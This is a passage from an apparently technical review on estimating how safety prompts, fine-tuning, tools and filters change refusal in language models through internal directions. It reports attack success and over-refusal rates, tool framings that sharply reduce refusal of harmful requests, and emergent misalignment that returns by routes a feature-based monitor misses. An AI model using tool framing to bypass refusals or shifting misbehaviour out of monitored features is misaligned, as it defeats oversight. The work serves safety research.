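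Much of the apparent strength of even the Klan result comes from the linear equations. Imai and colleagues repeated the analysis without these equations, after reducing each measurement to two values. Their new parameter was the largest difference in the share of people who would respond in any particular way, between those with high and those with low mediator values. The estimates could reach zero once this difference passed about 0.02. The two parameters are not directly comparable, but refusal is a yes-or-no outcome that often depends on a threshold, so a large ρ̃ from a linear model offers little reassurance in a study of refusal.

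### Mediational E-values

In 2019 Louisa Smith and Tyler VanderWeele proposed a simpler summary, the mediational E-value. The analyst writes the indirect effect as a risk ratio, RR, which is one rate divided by another, and inverts it if it is below 1. Then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The resulting E-value is approximately how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both the mediator and the outcome, each as a risk ratio, to explain away the indirect effect. Applying the formula to the confidence limit nearer 1 gives the strength of association needed to make the estimate inconclusive. For example, *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities* reports an E-value of 1.92 for an indirect effect among older women in Germany, and 1.67 for the confidence limit. *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting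 Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours* interprets its smaller E-values, many of them between 1 and 1.6, as a sign that its findings are fragile.

In the earlier example with blatant and borderline requests, the prompted model refused 60% of requests, and the mediation formula without harmfulness predicted 40% with the shift undone. The risk ratio is therefore 1.5, which gives an E-value of 2.37. With the prompt present, blatant requests were three times as likely as borderline ones to have a high projection and five times as likely to be refused. Both ratios exceed 2.37, so harmfulness was strong enough to explain the whole estimated effect, and the true effect in that example was zero. An E-value that would be respectable in epidemiology can be far too low to rule out confounding in a study of refusal.

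Neither method covers confounders that the treatment changes. Imai and colleagues state that the omitted variables that produce the correlation ρ must come before the treatment. *The Mediating Role of Systemic Inflammation and Moderating Role of Race/Ethnicity*, a study of dementia, uses a separate model for a confounder that the treatment changes and uses E-values only for unmeasured confounding. A large E-value or ρ̃ therefore does not rule out a recanting witness, such as the opening words of a reply. A badly estimated refusal direction is an error in measuring the mediator, a problem that Imai and colleagues leave to future work.

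### The error that an edit introduces

Patching removes the confounding that ρ describes but leaves consistency in doubt. Let k be the largest change in the average outcome that the edit could cause apart from the mediator's value. Then

measured effect − k ≤ indirect effect ≤ measured effect + k

We can no longer claim a particular sign for the indirect effect once k exceeds the size of the measured effect. Estimating the mediated interaction requires two edits, one with the prompt and one without it, so their values of k add. Claims about the interaction are therefore more fragile than claims about either indirect effect.

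For the fall in Phi-4-mini's refusals, that threshold is 20.1 points. Goel and colleagues used random shifts as controls, and these give a rough guide to k. The table applies them to five results, with ranges in percentage points calculated from the published rates.

| Edit and outcome | Measured effect | Effect of random shift | Range if k equals the random effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Reddit, layer 16: shift removed, any refusal | 20.1 | 2.5 | 17.6 to 22.6 |
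| Phi-4-mini, Reddit, layer 21: shift removed, any refusal | 16.6 | 11.3 | 5.3 to 27.9 |
| Phi-4-mini, Reddit, layer 16: shift restored, any refusal | 8.8 | 0.6 | 8.2 to 9.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, SH-Detection, layer 16: shift restored, any refusal | 28.5 | 12.0 | 16.5 to 40.5 |
| Llama, Reddit, layer 18: shift removed, explicit refusal | 12.4 | 10.9 | 1.5 to 23.3 |

Even with the largest random effect in the table (12.0 points), the first result stays positive, ranging from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The third result's range, −3.2 to 20.8 points, includes zero.

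That symmetrical range may be too pessimistic about the third result. The main experiments included twelve random shifts, covering both models, all three datasets and both kinds of run. Nine lowered refusal, two left it unchanged and one raised it. If disturbing the activations tends to lower refusal, then some of the 20.1-point fall comes from the disturbance, while the 8.8-point rise occurred despite it. A researcher with enough controls could set separate limits for error in each direction.

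The random shifts do not set an upper bound on k. Goel and colleagues describe one random direction for each test, and the effect of one is weak evidence of how large the effect of another might be. Random directions are also a weak control because they could miss a dormant pathway that an edit along the refusal direction activates. The average can also hide changes that cancel. A net fall of 2.5 points could mean that the random shift turned 10% of replies from refusals into non-refusals and another 7.5% from non-refusals into refusals.

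More controls would make k more credible. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models that take both images and text for individual neurons that drive refusal. They patched each candidate on 250 harmful queries, did the same to 300 control neurons, and converted the candidate's average effect into a score:

Z = (candidate's effect − mean control effect) / standard deviation of control effects

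They drew the controls from each layer in proportion to the number of candidates there, so that candidates could not stand out just because their layer was sensitive. Their p-values assume that control effects follow a normal distribution, and 300 controls are too few to check that assumption in the far tail.

For a direction, a researcher can set k close to the largest effect among the structured control directions described earlier. With 40 controls, another direction of the same kind has a 1 in 41 chance of having a larger effect than all of them. This probability applies only to errors that resemble the controls' effects.

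### Which choices to vary

A single k describes one experiment, but other researchers could reasonably have run it differently. Eight choices deserve a check:

| Choice | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Single layers and growing ranges of layers | The effect at every layer tried, including the failures |
| Position | The request, the chat-format tokens, all tokens | Which tokens each patch covered |
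| Dose | 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the natural shift | The effect and the share of degenerate replies at each dose |
| Direction estimate | New samples of training prompts, a second method | Cosine similarities and the spread of effects |
| Prompt wording | Several versions of the same instructions | Variation between versions, separately from requests |
| Counterfactual prompt | No prompt, a neutral prompt of equal length | The natural shift and total effect for each |
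| Outcome metric | Any refusal, explicit refusal, log-odds | All four average outcomes on each scale |
| Judge | A second judge, hand-labelled replies | Error rates in each of the four conditions |

For Phi-4-mini, moving to layer 21 reduced the 20.1-point effect by 3.5 points, and counting only explicit refusals at layer 16 reduced it by 4.1. The scale of the added vector mattered far more. On 200 guided Reddit posts, adding 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 times the original difference vector raised refusal from 1.0% to 10.5%, 44.5% and 94.5%, respectively, and 62.5% of the replies at 0.75 were degenerate.

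If the judge is equally accurate in every condition, the measured difference is (a + b − 1) times the true one, where a is the share of real refusals it detects and b is the share of other replies it correctly passes. With a = 90% and b = 95%, a measured difference of 20.1 points corresponds to a true effect of 23.6, so uniform errors make effects look smaller. Errors that differ between conditions can produce an apparent effect where there is none. To account for all 20.1 points, the judge would have to catch every refusal at baseline and miss 57% of them in the edited runs. An error that large is unlikely, but an edit that softens the wording of refusals could cause a smaller one, which hand-labelling a sample from each condition would reveal.

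Even with only two options each, the eight choices give 256 combinations. Few researchers can run them all, so it makes sense to name one main version of the analysis in advance, vary one choice at a time, and then test a few combinations of choices that seem likely to interact, such as layer and dose.

### How unstable similar findings have been

Research on circuits, the small sets of components and connections thought to carry out a task, shows that varying these choices can greatly change the result. The discoverers of an early example, the circuit in GPT-2 Small for choosing between two names, reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* recalculated this score with other reasonable forms of patching and got values from below 0% to above 100%.

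The score also depended on the order of averaging. The original score was one average divided by another. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher figures, and a few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent. The "percent mediated" has the same weakness if a researcher averages it over individual requests.

Some of this variation arises because different patches measure different effects. In one tiny model built by hand, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection's value to zero broke the model, while replacing it with the value from another input changed nothing. Three search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of patch as the search. Results from a no-prompt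 baseline and a neutral-prompt baseline may likewise differ because they measure two different effects, so averaging them would be a mistake.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much connection effects and the circuits found from them vary. When they patched every connection in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was typically about half its mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They then searched for circuits in three models on resampled data. The average overlap between two circuits, calculated as the number of connections they shared divided by the number in either, was 0.561, where 1 means identical. In one model, changing how the search combined scores and what it patched in produced a circuit with an overlap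 of only 0.086 with a typical circuit.

These figures are less worrying for a study of one direction. If the standard deviation of the effects is half their mean, the average over 100 independent requests has a standard error of 5% of the mean. Circuits change so much because the search uses a cutoff to decide which connections to keep, and a small change in score can move a connection across it. The circuits in the last comparison also had only 10 to 33 connections, so a few substitutions lower the overlap a lot. Fixing the direction, layer and positions beforehand avoids this cutoff, but a researcher who searches for them should repeat the whole search on resampled data.

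Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims for a stronger result, guaranteeing that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

### Resampling, paired tests and multiple layers

The four runs for a request belong together, so a bootstrap should resample requests and keep all their runs, including the controls. Treating several sampled replies to one request as separate requests, or near-copies of a request as independent, would make the uncertainty look too small. If the study estimated the direction from data, each resample should include a new estimate, or the interval will apply only to that one vector.

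For yes-or-no outcomes, Goel and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the same posts under two conditions and counts only those whose outcome changed. If an edit has no effect, changes in either direction are equally likely. They do not give the two counts behind the 20.1-point fall, but the published rates limit them. Of 646 posts, the model refused about 228 at baseline and 98 after the edit, so at least 130 posts changed and at most 326 did. If b posts stopped being refused and c became refused, the standard error of the difference is

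√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error between 1.6 and 2.7 points. Using the larger value, the 95% interval is about 14.8 to 25.4 points. If we widen it by a k of 12.0 on each side, the lower limit is still 2.8 points, so on these figures neither sampling error nor a disturbance of that size explains the fall.

The same result would remain significant under almost any correction for multiple testing. This matters because Goel and colleagues did not correct their intervention tests. Their comparison of real and random shifts contains 96 tests across models, datasets and outcomes, so about five would fall below the usual 5% threshold even if no edit had any effect. Whether weaker results remain significant depends on the method of correction, even if we correct only for the six tests of whether removing the shift changes overall refusal, one for each pairing of model and dataset.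 The weakest of these results, for Llama on X-Sensitive, has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. It fails the Bonferroni correction, which requires every p-value to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. All six pass under Holm's method, which applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it at each step.

Searching over layers needs the same care. With 32 independent tests of layers that have no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 81%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Li and colleagues limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, which suits a search that returns a list of neurons. For a claim about the single best layer, a researcher can run each control direction at every layer, record its largest effect, and compare the refusal direction's largest effect with those.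 A test on new requests, already recommended for choosing a direction, also solves the problem and takes less computation.

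## Changes to training, tools and filters

Developers often try to make a system safer without changing its system prompt, for example by fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples), changing the tools or documents it can use, or adding a filter that blocks harmful replies. The definitions of the four outcomes stay the same, but the way to produce the two mixed ones depends on the change.

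### Fine-tuning and the meaning of a direction

When fine-tuning is the treatment, 0 denotes the original model and 1 the fine-tuned one. To produce Y(0, M(1)), a researcher runs a request through the fine-tuned model, saves the projection, and inserts it into the original model's run on the same request. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls this cross-model activation patching under a fixed input. Matching positions is easier than when the treatment is a safety prompt, because both models process identical text.

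The difficulty is that d may not mean the same thing in both networks. Suppose the outcome is w₀ · h plus a constant in the original model and w₁ · h plus a constant in the fine-tuned one, and training shifts the projection by s. Then

- pure indirect effect = (w₀ · d)s
- total indirect effect = (w₁ · d)s

A prompt cannot produce an interaction in a linear model, but fine-tuning can, because it also changes the weights that respond to the projection. If w₀ · d is 0 and w₁ · d is 1, shifting the projection by 2 does nothing in the original model and adds 2 to the outcome in the fine-tuned one. The interaction is a legitimate finding if the projection represents refusal in both models but affects the outcome only in the fine-tuned one. If training has moved refusal to another direction, the patch inserts a value that no longer represents refusal.

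A researcher can check by estimating the direction separately in each model and comparing the results, by patching between the models both ways, or by adding the same amount of the direction to both models and comparing their responses.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. The direction separating true from false statements was similar in both and could steer either model. The refusal directions differed. The post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had limited effect in the post-trained model. For factual knowledge, the asymmetry was reversed. Activations patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, while patches the other way often failed. A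 successful patch from one model to another therefore does not show that the reverse patch would work.

Cosine similarity doesn't measure how strongly later layers respond to a direction, so finding similar directions in the two models is not enough either. The researcher can compare the responses by applying the same dose to each model. If one model does not respond at all, the researcher still has to check whether its projection separates the same harmful and harmless requests as the other model's.

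### Patching between models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced cross-model activation patching to explain an unexpected improvement in Llama-7B after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The models read descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", and had to name the object in one of them. The original model was right 66% of the time, compared with 82% for two fine-tuned versions.

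Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of groups of attention heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, so the pure indirect effect was about as large as the total effect of 16 points. These heads act directly on the model's output, so copying them also carries over any improvement they received from earlier heads. Prakash and colleagues note that the copying could have failed, because the models might have encoded the information in different subspaces. They patched only into the original model, so the total indirect effect is unknown.

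*Alignment is Localized* (2025) later swapped whole layers between a base model and one trained on human preferences, and measured how much this raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. *Weight Patching* divides the effect on each input by the gap between the two models on that input, then averages these ratios. Like any "percent mediated" averaged over requests, the result can be unstable.

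In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks and exchanged the cache of keys and values between the original and fine-tuned versions. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache. Putting the fine-tuned cache into the original model corresponds to the pure indirect effect, and putting the original cache into the fine-tuned model corresponds to the total indirect effect.

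| | Original cache suppresses the behaviour in the fine-tuned model | Original cache has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned cache produces the behaviour in the original model** | Replying in German, refusing everything, lowercase, misaligned advice, sycophancy | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Fine-tuned cache has little effect** | Misaligned advice in the Qwen models, if the patch omits the last prompt token | Extracting records, parsing sentences, converting spelling to pronunciation |

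The top right and bottom left cells match the two threshold cases, where either change is enough or both are necessary. For refusal, the patches worked in both directions, so most of that training acted through how the model processed the prompt. The transfer was weaker for some other behaviours. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned replies 7.2% of the time. The original model never gave misaligned replies on its own, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and reply.

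A whole cache contains far more than one projection, so these results do not identify a direction. They also come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on their own cache.

### Three ways to train refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, the September 2026 study that measured refusal at the first token, compares three training methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good replies. Reasoning-augmented SFT adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. ORPO trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows how often adversarial harmful prompts succeeded and how often the models refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

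| Training | Llama: attacks | Llama: over-refusal | Gemma: attacks | Gemma: over-refusal | Qwen: attacks | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO blocked the most attacks in every model, but the method may not be the only reason. ORPO needs paired replies, and the researchers used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, while they trained the SFT models on 20,000.

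The patching experiment used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For each trained model, the researchers copied activations from its run on the harmless request into its run on the harmful one, first one layer at a time, then one component at a time. They scaled the effect so that 1 meant the model's preference between refusing and complying on the harmful request matched its preference on the harmless one.

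The important components varied with the training method. In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 opposed refusal, with an effect of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After SFT with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect, +0.90. Some rankings of components were unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the average rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.39 for Gemma trained with ORPO, compared with 0.93 for Gemma trained with reasoning.

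The treatment in these patches is the change from a harmful request to a harmless one. No run combines one model's weights with another model's projection, so the study shows that training changes how a model produces refusals, but does not estimate how much of the training's benefit passes through a direction. Such an estimate could not assume that the models share a refusal direction, because all three methods moved it away from the base model's. Even the SFT and ORPO directions in Gemma had a cosine similarity of only 0.72 to 0.8 in the later layers. In the simplest linear case, patching along one instead of the other would recover 52 to 64% of an effect.

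The same steering dose also had different effects in different models. At the layers where the refusal direction was most pronounced, a dose of 20 lowered attack success by 18.8 percentage points in Gemma trained with reasoning and by 8.0 in Gemma trained with plain SFT. In Qwen, the reductions were 1.6 and 27.2 points respectively. The layers and directions differed between models, so these results are not a clean comparison of sensitivity. A more basic problem is that scores varied even at a dose of zero. Qwen trained with ORPO scored 49.5% on a knowledge test with the edit installed at one set of layers and 57.0% at another. Adding zero times a vector cannot change an activation, so something else in the procedure must have differed. The researchers acknowledge that installing the edit can change the baseline, but steering effects of a few points are hard to trust until someone finds out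 why.

### Requests that arrive through a tool

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the weights and the harmful request fixed and changed the system prompt, the available tools and the instruction on how to respond. Because the weights stay the same, the treatment is in effect a prompt. "Tool mediation" in the title means that the model acts through a tool. They tested eight models, and the table shows four of them.

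| Refusal rate | Conversation | Prompt for an agent, no tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Refusal fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 points from the first column to the last. Making the tools visible accounted for 35 to 88% of the fall, or 23 to 62% when the system prompt no longer told the model to make tool calls. The first and last columns use different measures, since a language model judged the conversations while software checked for harmful tool calls.

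Rodríguez and colleagues estimated a harm direction in each setting. The two directions had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, although each separated harmful from harmless requests in the other setting. At similar harm projections, models refused less often in the tool setting. Among the third of requests with the lowest projections, the gap in refusal rates was 43 to 98 percentage points.

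These results are not a mediation estimate, because no run set a tool request's projection to the value it would have had in conversation. Comparing refusal at matched projections resembles estimating a controlled direct effect, but it compares different requests, which may differ in other ways that affect refusal. In another experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues ablated neurons and found that the harm projection depends on partly different neurons in conversation and in tool use. That experiment concerns what produces the mediator and does not show how the mediator affects refusal.

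They conclude that tools change how harm leads to refusal rather than reducing perceived harm. Part of their evidence is that the shift along the harm direction, 0.70 to 1.36 standard deviations, was unremarkable compared with shifts along 400 random directions. But a shift of ordinary size can have a large effect if refusal is unusually sensitive to that direction. In the tool setting, refusal rose almost like a step as the harm projection increased, whereas in conversation it was comparatively flat. If those curves reflect causation, the pure indirect effect would be near zero, because inserting the tool projection into a conversation would change little. The total indirect effect could still be large, since restoring the conversational projection in a tool run could bring back many refusals. The four runs would test this with only one set of weights.

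### Retrieved text

Retrieval also changes the prompt, by adding documents from a search to the model's input, but the developer controls the search rather than the exact words. Each request may receive different text, so "adding retrieval" has many versions, and the search may return different documents for harmful requests than for harmless ones. A researcher can save the documents for each request and reuse them in every run that includes retrieval. Using unrelated documents of the same length as a baseline separates the effect of the content from the effect of a longer input. The estimate applies to the collection of documents that was searched, and updating that collection changes the treatment.

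### Filters and the replies that pass them

An output filter checks a reply after the model has written it. The activations that produced the reply are the same with or without the filter, so M(1) equals M(0), both indirect effects are zero, and the whole effect is direct. This holds even if the filter uses the projection to decide what to block, because the filter changes how the projection affects the output but doesn't change the projection's value. It no longer holds if the system asks the model to try again after a block or leaves the block message in the conversation, because the model then processes new text.

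Analysts who keep only the replies that passed the filter can still find a false association between the filter and the projection. Suppose a model responds to 100 harmful requests, and the filter blocks 80% of the harmful replies and none of the refusals.

| Refusal projection | Requests | Refusals | Harmful replies | Replies that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 5 | 46 |
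| Low | 50 | 15 | 35 | 22 |

Without the filter, half of the replies come from runs with a high projection. Among replies that pass the filter, 46 of 68 (68%) do. The filter only removed replies from runs where the projection was low, but this makes it look as if the filter raised the projection. Logs that store only delivered replies have this bias. Recording activations for every request and counting a blocked reply as an outcome avoids it.

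### Separating a prompt from a filter

Suppose a developer adds a safety prompt and an output filter at the same time, and the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply falls from 40% to 6%. Before patching anything, a researcher should test all four combinations, which statisticians call a factorial design:

| Harmful replies delivered | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 40% | 10% |
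| Safety prompt | 15% | 6% |

The prompt alone removes 25 points and the filter alone removes 30, but together they remove 34. Their effects overlap by 21 points because both prevent many of the same harmful replies. Only the prompt's effect can pass through the model's activations, and adding the filter reduces that effect from 25 points to 4.

Now suppose that undoing the prompt's shift along the refusal direction raises harmful replies from 15% to 25% without the filter, and from 6% to 9% with it. Measured on the model's own replies, the total indirect effect is 10 of the prompt's 25 points, or 40%. An analyst who patched only the full pipeline and compared the result with the original system would report 3 of 34 points, or 9%. The prompt has the same effect inside the model in both cases, but the filter catches most of the extra harmful replies that appear when the shift is undone.

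The factorial design takes little extra work here. If the filter acts only on finished replies, the researcher can generate replies with and without the prompt, save them, and apply the filter afterwards. Replies from the patched runs can be handled the same way. Fine-tuning can be a third factor, which makes eight combinations and requires replies from both the original and the fine-tuned model.

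### Training on a direction

A developer who trusts a direction may want to train the model on it, for example by penalising activations linked to harmful behaviour. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the behaviour or by producing it through activations that the penalty does not cover. In the second case, the direction no longer indicates the harmful behaviour as it did when the developer chose it.

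In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) observed both results while studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as giving bad financial advice makes a model misbehave more widely. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that changed during such training. They kept the features that induced misaligned replies when steered one way in the original model and reduced such replies when steered the other way in the misaligned model. This tests the features in both models but, like other calibrated steering, it shows that the features can control the behavior, not that they mediate the effect of training on it.

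They then repeated the training with a penalty on any feature that moved further towards misalignment than in the original model. For a feature z that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z_trained − z_original)²

At one strength, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, averaged over six training topics. Incoherent replies increased by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Misalignment returned under prolonged training despite the penalty, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence consistent with the model using other features or layers. Loos and Eberle summarise a further test in which inserting the original model's activations at the prompt's tokens reduced the misalignment that had returned, most strongly at earlier layers.

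A monitor limited to the penalised features could miss this relapse, because the training holds them near their original values. In a mediation analysis limited to those features, M(1) would be close to M(0), and the relapse would count as a direct effect. That would be correct for those features, but another internal representation could still carry the behaviour. After training on a direction, researchers therefore need to estimate directions again in the new model and test whether the old one still predicts and controls the behaviour. They can also keep some directions out of the training objective as another check, although training may alter those too.
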